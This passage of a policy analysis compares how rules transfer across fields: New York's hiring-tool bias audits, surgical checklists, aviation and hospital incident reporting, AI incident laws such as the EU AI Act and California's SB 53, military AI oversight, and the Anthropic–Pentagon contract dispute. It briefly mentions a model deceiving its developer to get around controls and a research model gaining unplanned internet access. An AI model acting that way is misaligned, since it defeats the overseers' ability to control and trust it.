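Despite their findings, Wright and colleagues consider the law a useful first step. They think it is most likely to help by making employers measure their results and discuss whether they need these tools. One employer told them it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. That would reduce bias from software, but nobody audits the people who took over the screening, and they may be just as biased.

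The institutions that support financial auditing also developed slowly. In 1933, Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public, but it did not create a board to oversee auditors until 2002. However, New York State had been licensing accountants since 1896, so the 1933 law could rely on an established profession. New York City required bias audits before any comparable profession existed.

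Wright and colleagues propose requiring audits of any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Both retailers in the example would then need an audit. Wright and colleagues also want employers to file audits in a standard format in one public database. Of the proposed repairs, these two seem the most valuable because they would let the city see which audits were missing.

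To fill the gap in standards, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts the financial audit more closely. Its criteria for New York cover the impact ratios as well as how the employer governs the tool and assesses its risks. Given the PIP case, the governance and risk checks should supplement the ratios, not replace them.

Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. A bad audit would then have consequences, but a fixed minimum of 0.8 would penalize the employer with ten men and ten women for what may be chance. The minimum would work better combined with a significance test. Employers could not meet it just by raising one group's scores, because federal law has banned adjusting employment test scores by race or sex since 1991. They would have to change what the tool measures or stop using it.

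None of these changes would remove the auditor's financial interest in pleasing the client. The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and colleagues. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than those hired in the usual way to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. New York could do the same by charging a levy on employers that use hiring tools, but it would first need to identify them.

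## Aviation checklists and incident reports in hospitals and AI

New York's bias audits check hiring tools once a year, whereas airlines depend more on two everyday habits. Crews run through a checklist at fixed points in each flight, and staff report mistakes even when no one gets hurt. Hospitals began copying both in earnest after 1999, when the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery* describes that estimate as the catalyst for a worldwide patient safety movement. The EU and California now require reports of some AI incidents. Researchers can rarely measure how well a borrowed rule works, but they could do so for the checklist in hospitals, which already counted deaths and complications.

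### What surgeons took from pilots

In October 1935 a prototype Boeing bomber crashed just after take-off in Ohio, killing two of the men aboard. The crew had forgotten to release a lock that kept the control surfaces from moving while the plane was parked. They were experienced, but flying the aircraft took more steps than people reliably remember, so army pilots began to carry short written lists for each stage of a flight.

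The World Health Organization published its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud in three stages. Before the anaesthetic, staff check the patient's identity, allergies and the site of the operation. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon describes what could go wrong, and the team confirms that the patient has had any needed antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms that no sponge or needle is missing.

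Hospital checklists took their fixed pauses and spoken answers from the cockpit, but the purpose of the checklist changed. Macrae and Stewart (2019), in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*, explain that other industries first build a working team, through shared training for emergencies and standard ways of speaking, and then give it a checklist. Hospitals often hoped that the checklist would create the team. An airline's checklist is also backed by other safeguards, such as a list of the faults an aircraft may fly with, which can run to 400 pages or more, whereas about a fifth of surgical procedures start with equipment missing.

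### Results in eight hospitals, Ontario and Norway

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They recorded patient outcomes before and after each hospital introduced it. The results made the checklist famous, and thousands of hospitals adopted it.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before and the three months after adoption at 101 of the province's hospitals, almost all of those that perform surgery.

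Neither study had a control group. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals in 2009 and 2010. Five surgical specialties began without the checklist and started using it in random order, so the researchers could compare specialties that had switched with others that had not yet done so over the same period.

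| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, without and with the checklist | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 | 2,212 and 2,263 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% | 1.6% to 1.0% |
| Fall in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 0.7 (0.2 to 1.2) | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% | 19.9% to 11.5% |
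| Fall in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 4.0 (2.7 to 5.3) | 0.04 (−0.12 to 0.20) | 8.4 (6.3 to 10.5) |

Only the last interval was published. The others are simple calculations from the reported rates, because Haynes and colleagues gave no confidence intervals and Urbach and colleagues gave theirs as odds ratios. Ontario's odds ratio for death was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so the data fit anything from a 20 percent cut in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. They rule out the near-halving Haynes and colleagues saw, but not a smaller benefit. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 percent was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

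The Norwegian figures in the table leave out operations where staff skipped some or all of the checklist after its introduction. With all 3,083 operations included, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4, which is still a large drop.

### Why the results differ

Part of the first study's effect may have come from the study itself, because the team that designed the checklist also tested it and staff knew that researchers were counting complications. Results from individual hospitals partly support this suspicion. One hospital in a rich country carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked for 94 percent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better teamwork, extra care under observation, or chance could explain the drop. The cause is easier to see at a hospital in a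 poorer country, where the share of patients given antibiotics on time rose from 30 to 96 percent and the wound infection rate fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent.

Ontario also had less room to improve, because about 61 percent of its operations were day surgery, which very few patients die from. But this explains only part of the result, because even among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71 percent before the checklist to 1.58 percent after it. The starting rate was higher than in the first study, partly because Ontario also counted deaths after discharge.

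The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered more. In the first study, each hospital had a local leader, identified weaknesses in its care, adjusted the checklist to its routines and received a visit from the researchers. The Norwegian hospitals also adapted the checklist and taught staff with standard lectures. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some special programme or education, but the province required no team training, and most hospitals used the same national version. Many had to start at about the same time, including 37 in April 2010. Ontario did less to adapt the checklist and make staff familiar with it, the two tests that Berkowitz and colleagues applied to countries.

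Scotland had better results with a nationwide checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a study of all the country's acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014, which linked the checklist to a 36.6 percent relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who had no surgery showed no similar improvement. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so the study cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

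Ontario's rule also rewarded the wrong thing. Hospitals had to publish the percentage of operations in which they used a checklist, and after June 2010 the reported figure for the province never fell below 98 percent. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, doubts such figures. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, compared staff records with video of the pause before the first cut in 212 blood vessel procedures at one hospital. Staff recorded 95.5 percent of the items as done, but the video showed 46.8 percent. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the pause. Compliance was much higher in *Does the surgical safety checklist need a co-pilot?*, a video study of 45 planned gynaecological operations, which found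 full compliance at the first two pauses and 80 percent at the third.

Reviews of the wider evidence have found mixed results. De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found that complications fell significantly in 10 of 20 studies and deaths in 4 of 18. They reported significant falls in deaths only in developing countries, including a randomised trial of 700 patients in India in which 10 percent died without the checklist and 5.7 percent with it. The contrast between rich and poor countries is not quite as clear as they suggest, because they attribute to Jordan the results of the hospital that already followed the six steps, which Haynes and colleagues place in a high-income country. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) covers 300 studies, only 38 percent of which described at all how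 teams went through the checklist. In those that did, the benefit was clearer for communication and safety culture than for patients' survival.

This evidence suggests that the checklist helps when it changes what a team does, and a mandate enforced by counting completed forms can't produce that change. The Norwegian trial is the best evidence that the checklist reduces complications even in a rich country, though its effect on deaths there is much less certain.

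### Reporting mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

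The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA still pays for.

Suppose a pilot climbs above the assigned altitude by mistake and reports it to NASA on a form. Analysts with aviation experience read the form and may phone the pilot with questions. They then remove the pilot's name and return the identifying part of the form as proof of the report. The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It can still record a violation if it learns of the mistake from radar, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days, did not act deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. NASA sends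 warnings to the FAA, airlines and manufacturers. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents.

### England's filing cabinets

England's health service set up its National Reporting and Learning System in 2003, and it succeeded at collecting reports. By 2019 it was receiving more than two million a year, according to Macrae and Stewart. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* puts the total for the American aviation reporting system at about 1.25 million over roughly its first four decades.

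Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, thinks that hospitals copied the wrong part of the aviation model and that "we collect too much and do too little". Reformers had hoped that reporting would work as it does in aviation, where the discovery of a faulty orange wire in one aircraft leads airlines everywhere to check the same wire. That depends on people who investigate the report and have the authority to get the wire replaced. Aviation had been investigating accidents for decades before it began collecting reports, but health care had not. Macrae compares the result to British Airways in 1989, which had 47 filing cabinets of old investigations that nobody could search properly.

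English hospitals asked staff to report any unintended event that harmed a patient or could have. About a fifth of the reports concerned falls, which Macrae thinks hospitals could count in other ways. Managers treated a rising number of reports as a sign of a good safety culture, though repeated reports of one problem may mean that nobody has fixed it. Staff often reported to their own supervisors, whereas an airline's safety team usually answers directly to the board. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* found lower reporting rates where staff thought the hospital punished people who reported, and higher rates where it kept reports confidential and told staff the outcome.

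Macrae's argument rests on expert judgment, not measurement, and flying has become safer for many reasons besides incident reports. But England acted on the argument in 2017, when it became the first country to set up a national investigator for health care, which looks for causes and does not assign blame. Both Macrae and Stewart have worked there, so they are not neutral about its value. In 2025 the government announced plans to move the investigator into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. The move would undo some of the separation between investigator and regulator, the kind of separation that made pilots willing to talk to NASA.

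### Incident reports under AI laws

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. A company that sells a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. It normally has 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. This duty starts in December 2027 for hiring tools. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025.

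California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can report incidents too. The schemes differ from the older ones in several ways:

| | US aviation | English hospitals from 2003 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
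|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers and other staff | Hospital staff | The company | The developer, or anyone else who chooses to |
| What counts | Unsafe events and near misses | Events that harmed a patient or could have | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, dangerous deception of the developer by a model |
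| Protection | No names, and a waiver of many penalties | Varied by hospital | Confidentiality and whistleblower law, but no waiver | Exemption from public records law and protection for safety staff, but no waiver |
| Who investigates | An independent board, for accidents | Mostly the hospital | The company first, then the authority if it chooses | The office reviews reports but has no duty to investigate |

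Aviation learns most from near misses, which AI laws mostly leave out. OpenAI paused in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. When such an event injures nobody, SB 53 covers it only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An airline would want a report of the equivalent event regardless.

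The laws also make the company responsible for reporting, to a body that may help to punish it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to report. A fine gives companies a reason to report what others will discover anyway, but much less reason to report what only they know. Employees have some protection if they go to the authorities, but neither law offers an engineer who admits a mistake anything like the NASA waiver.

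A pilot usually notices when the plane is at the wrong altitude, but bias in a hiring tool can stay hidden even from the company that sells it. The EU's 15-day reporting period begins when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never compares its tool's results across age groups may have nothing to report.

SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than a set amount of computing power. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that such a threshold misses the ability models can gain from extra computing power when they answer, or from connections to tools.

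South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of the largest models to set up systems to monitor and respond to safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report them.

There is little official data so far. California's office does not have to publish anonymised yearly summaries until January 2027, and the AI Act does not require authorities to publish the reports they receive. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, lists more than a thousand incidents. Most come from news stories, so it misses harms that no journalist hears about.

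Driverless cars have the longest record. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and has published thousands of their reports. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to the agency left out the dragging, although the car's video showed it. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2024. The case supports Macrae's view that a first report is only a reason to investigate, and it shows why investigators need the recordings as well as the company's account.

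### Starting with imperfect reports

Supporters of the AI laws can reasonably reply that no reporting system starts out well designed. American aviation changed its system within a year, after it became clear that pilots would not confide in the FAA. Macrae himself says that reporting criteria can develop as people learn more about the risks. Even a biased collection of reports can reveal a kind of failure no one had thought to test for.

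Incident reporting also suits AI better than hospitals in two respects. Millions of people may use the same model, so a flaw that one user finds is like the orange wire, and the developer can often fix it for everyone. Hospitals have nothing like a flight recorder, as Macrae and Stewart note, but an AI company can log a system's inputs and outputs. If it also keeps the old version, investigators can rerun the incident. The AI Act helps by requiring a company to tell the authorities before it alters a high-risk system in a way that could hide the cause.

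England's experience suggests that an overly broad definition of an incident is easier to fix than a lack of investigators. England could have narrowed its definition at any time, but it collected reports for 14 years before it had a national body to investigate them. California could begin by adding near misses to its definition and paying a few engineers, with no role in issuing fines, to investigate the most surprising reports. *Incident reporting and patient safety* similarly argues that in health care, studying a few incidents thoroughly is probably more useful than looking quickly at many.

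## Civilian AI rules in the armed forces

A weapon is meant to harm someone, unlike a surgical checklist, which is meant to keep people safe. Armed forces still adopt many civilian AI rules because companies develop the most capable models for civilian customers and sell them with civilian safeguards and contract terms. The Orange Book's rules moved the other way, from the military into business.

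### How defence differs

The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters, but forbids them to target civilians or to attack when they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. It also requires feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. A civilian safety rule would count every death as a failure, so the military has to rewrite it to focus on harm to the wrong people. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, takes this approach. It aims to reduce "unintended engagements" to an acceptable level, and specifies that this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

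Military AI also faces an enemy who tries to make it fail, while a program that detects collapsed lungs may do badly at a new hospital without anyone trying to fool it. In a war the other side sets out decoys, jams signals and changes its methods once it learns how a weapon picks targets, so test results can quickly go out of date. Directive 3000.09 handles this better than most civilian rules because it requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It also requires a new review of an approved weapon if the expected countermeasures change beyond what the original approval covered.

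Many civilian rules rely on outsiders to notice problems. New York makes employers publish their audits, but an army that published the weak points of its target recognition would help the enemy. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as saying little about how it applies the directive. The state also regulates the systems it buys, as it did with the Nimrod.

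### Two rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For most systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

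Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the phrase "human judgment" requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a human in the loop.

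| | Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Developers of high-risk systems, with a related duty on the organisations using them | Pentagon officials, commanders and operators |
| When a person must be able to act | While the system is running | At any stage from planning to attack, depending on the weapon |
| Who approves the system | Usually the developer itself | Three senior officials before development and three before use, with exemptions |
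| Legal force | EU law, backed by fines | Internal policy, which the Pentagon can waive or rewrite |

The directive is stricter than the AI Act about approval but much vaguer about what the human has to do. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, points out that the phrase had been central to the American position in UN talks, so changing it would have been very significant.

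### Seconds to approve an interception

Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. The figures here are invented. The computer needs 10 seconds to track and classify it, and by then it is 12 kilometres away. The ship's interceptor must hit it at least 3 kilometres out and takes 5 seconds to fly that far, during which the missile covers another 1.5 kilometres. The ship therefore has to fire before the missile comes within 4.5 kilometres. The operator has

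(12 − 4.5) / 0.3 = 25 seconds

to approve the shot. If five missiles arrive together, that leaves 5 seconds for each. If a single missile flies at 900 metres per second, it is only 6 kilometres away when the computer finishes, and the ship needed to fire at 7.5 kilometres. The operator then has no time at all.

The AI Act doesn't cover warships, but suppose a navy adopted Article 14 anyway. One operator might be able to decide in 25 seconds, but a second person's separate confirmation would take up much of that time. The stop button is a deeper problem, because Article 14 assumes that a system can halt in a safe state. That is usually true of a hiring tool, but halting a missile defence leaves the crew exposed, and an enemy might try to trick the operator into doing it. The article does let oversight vary with the risk and the context, so a lawyer could argue that deciding when to switch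 on automatic fire is enough. Article 14 would then require little more than the directive does.

Under the directive, the captain can exercise judgment earlier by limiting automatic fire to fast, low objects coming from one direction during a period when no friendly aircraft are due. The ship's system probably wouldn't need the senior review either. The directive exempts weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against time-critical attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people and an operator supervises them. But it defines supervision as the ability to stop the weapon's attack before unacceptable damage occurs, and the operator might rarely have time to do that against the faster missile.

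### What operators do under pressure

Operators with more time have made fatal mistakes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The next month another Patriot killed a US Navy pilot. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust it. That design and training made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

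Trusting a machine too little can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested when people distrust AI and when they rely on it too much, in an experiment published in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a computer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This supports training operators thoroughly, since a short introduction could increase over-reliance. But the participants were members of the public at no risk, so the study can't show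 how a tired crew would behave.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 men in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was male, although the army knew the program was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked targets independently.

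Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exclusions for time-critical defence. This minimum would be easy to check in a log, but the reviews that +972 described would have met it, since they lasted about 20 seconds. A rule for target lists, which do not require the speed of missile defence, should therefore specify what evidence the reviewer has to examine.

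Directive 3000.09 mostly doesn't cover such lists, because it applies to weapons and not to separate planning software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House version of the 2027 defence bill would extend it to mission planning. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate text that would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected targets. This would bring the directive closer to Article 14. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the bill still doesn't explain what human judgment would look like.

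### The Pentagon's responsible-AI guidance

The Pentagon adopted its own AI principles in February 2020, almost three years before NIST, the civilian standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The principles state that the Pentagon's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and a 2022 strategy assigned particular offices to put them into practice. The NIST framework has four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out the setting and what could go wrong), measure (test for it) and manage (act on the results).

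In November 2023 the Pentagon released a Responsible AI Toolkit that drew on NIST's framework, earlier guidelines from the department's innovation unit, and an engineering standard. The toolkit turned general advice into questions for project staff to answer at each stage of a system's life. Its companion guide added operational and political risks to the social and technical ones. Directive 3000.09 had made the 2020 principles and the 2022 strategy compulsory for AI in weapons, which gave them more force than NIST's framework has ever had over a company.

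The Pentagon's adoption of the civilian framework looked promising by the two tests that Berkowitz and colleagues applied to countries that imported laws. The Pentagon adapted the framework, and its staff already knew similar principles. The outcome had more to do with who maintained the rules afterward, a question Kahn-Freund had raised about legal transplants.

In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half. Two months later the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a new AI strategy. Its section on responsible AI promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" (quoted in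 Defense One, 2026). The strategy also created a board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

On 5 June, President Trump issued the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), known as NSPM-11. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from governance first to adoption first. The memorandum replaced President Biden's on the same subject and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline fell in early September, but no new text seems to be public. Until one takes effect, the existing directive requires AI weapons to follow the 2020 principles, although the department's leaders have disowned much of the thinking behind them.

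There are reasonable arguments for the change. A slow approval can cost soldiers' lives if the enemy fields something better in the meantime. NSPM-11 also requires an annual review of the directive, which is an improvement for technology that changes this fast. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive never had a fixed review schedule before. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the 90 days, warning that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and that an enemy might provoke such accidents by manipulating the weapons. The Patriot cases make his concern about friendly fire credible.

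Requirements set in statute are better protected from the waiver board. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the provisions of the 2026 defence act include a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. The department is also building new organisations for autonomous weapons while the directive is under revision. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported deadlines for a command that Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

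### Anthropic's contract terms

Software companies often require customers to agree to a usage policy that lists what they may not do, and Anthropic did the same in its military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

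Only the contract enforced those bans. Anthropic can detect harmful use on its commercial service and sometimes intervene. It cannot directly see what the Pentagon does with Claude Gov, and it has no technical means of enforcing the policy there. The policy was extended to the Pentagon without the means of enforcing it, much as Britain adopted Australia's system of union registration without its system of arbitration.

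In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. A civilian customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only go elsewhere, but the Pentagon could threaten the company. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

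Hegseth argued that no supplier should have a veto over the military, and said that other AI companies had not raised Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier. But it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

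The Pentagon is right that a company's terms are a poor place to set a country's limits on war, since voters can't change them and a competitor can offer looser ones. But "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* states that Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability. Anthropic's claim about reliability is also ordinary for a supplier, just as an engine maker can warn against flying above a certain height without claiming command of the air force.

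The wording also caused difficulty. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. The warship's automatic interceptor counts as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, but few people who want to ban autonomous killing are thinking of missile defence.

The courts have split. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply chain statute. The court also found that Anthropic could not access its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

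On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different statute, allowing it to continue removing Claude from its systems. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work. That fear doesn't directly contradict the California finding, because a supplier with no access to a deployed model could still train the next one differently.

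Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

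The government has changed its policy without waiting for the courts to rule. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the memorandum also bars unlawful surveillance. That ban does not address Anthropic's worry about surveillance that is still legal.

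### Why the AI Act leaves out the military

In *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Constantin (2026) writes that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not take the same form in Europe. However, the EU's AI Act would not have settled the dispute, because it excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies.

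The EU AI Act's preamble gives two main reasons for excluding military and national security uses. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member countries, and international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force. The first reason is strong, since those countries were unlikely to let the EU regulate their weapons. The second justifies only part of the exclusion. The law of armed conflict governs attacks, and many countries must check that new weapons comply with it, but it sets no testing standards for software and no outside body inspects those checks. It also has little bearing on intelligence agencies that watch their own countries' citizens in peacetime.

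The boundary is hard to enforce when a product serves both civilian and military customers. Suppose a company sells a program that recognises faces in drone footage. If it sells the program to both the army and the border police, it must comply with the Act. If it sells only to the police and the army later buys a copy, the army's use is exempt. If it develops the program only for the army, the Act does not apply until the police use it too, even for a week. The company would then have to document training data and design choices from years earlier, when it had no duty to do so. Writing such documentation in retrospect is how the Nimrod's safety case went wrong. If the program was classified, a civilian authority might never learn that the police had used it.

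The EU has partly filled this gap by putting a condition on its defence funding. Since 2021, the European Defence Fund has excluded lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people, while still funding defensive countermeasures such as the warship's interceptor. But the condition applies only to projects seeking EU money, so a country can still fund the excluded weapons itself.

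The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably, and limit the rest by type of target, area and duration. The UN secretary-general set a goal of concluding a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Red Cross's limits suit defence better than the human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because a commander can set them before an incoming missile appears. Article 14 would work better far from combat. A defence ministry could write it into contracts for software that ranks recruits or schedules repairs, where staff have time to question a result and no enemy is trying to fool the program.

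## What separates the rules that transferred from those that failed

The table compares the eight cases using the six questions for a borrowed rule. Several rules moved more than once, and for those the table scores the move with the longest record. It therefore covers implants and military aircraft, but not CE-marked hiring tools or AI companies' safety cases, which are too new to have results. A question mark means the evidence is thin.

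| Borrowed rule | Same kind of harm? | Evidence available? | Competent, independent checker? | Reason to comply? | Stable enough to check? | Same purpose? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military computer ratings in business | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly? | Mostly failed, though basic features lasted |
| Safety cases for military aircraft | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Failed on the Nimrod |
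| CE mark for implants | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, barring fraud | Yes | Mixed: failed, then stricter rules and too few checkers |
| Device approval for changing software | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Promising, with thin evidence on patients |
| Bank model rules for generative AI | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Regulators excluded it in 2026, before clear results |
| Financial-style audits of hiring tools | No | Partly | No | No | No? | No | Failed so far, though true compliance is unknown |
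| Cockpit checklists in surgery | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Mixed: clear benefit in Norway, little in Ontario |
| Civilian AI rules in the armed forces | No | Partly? | No | Partly? | No | No | Unsettled |

Safety cases for military aircraft have the most "yes" answers, but the Nimrod's safety case still missed the fire risk. So the number of "yes" answers doesn't determine whether a rule works, and a single "no" can be enough to make it fail.

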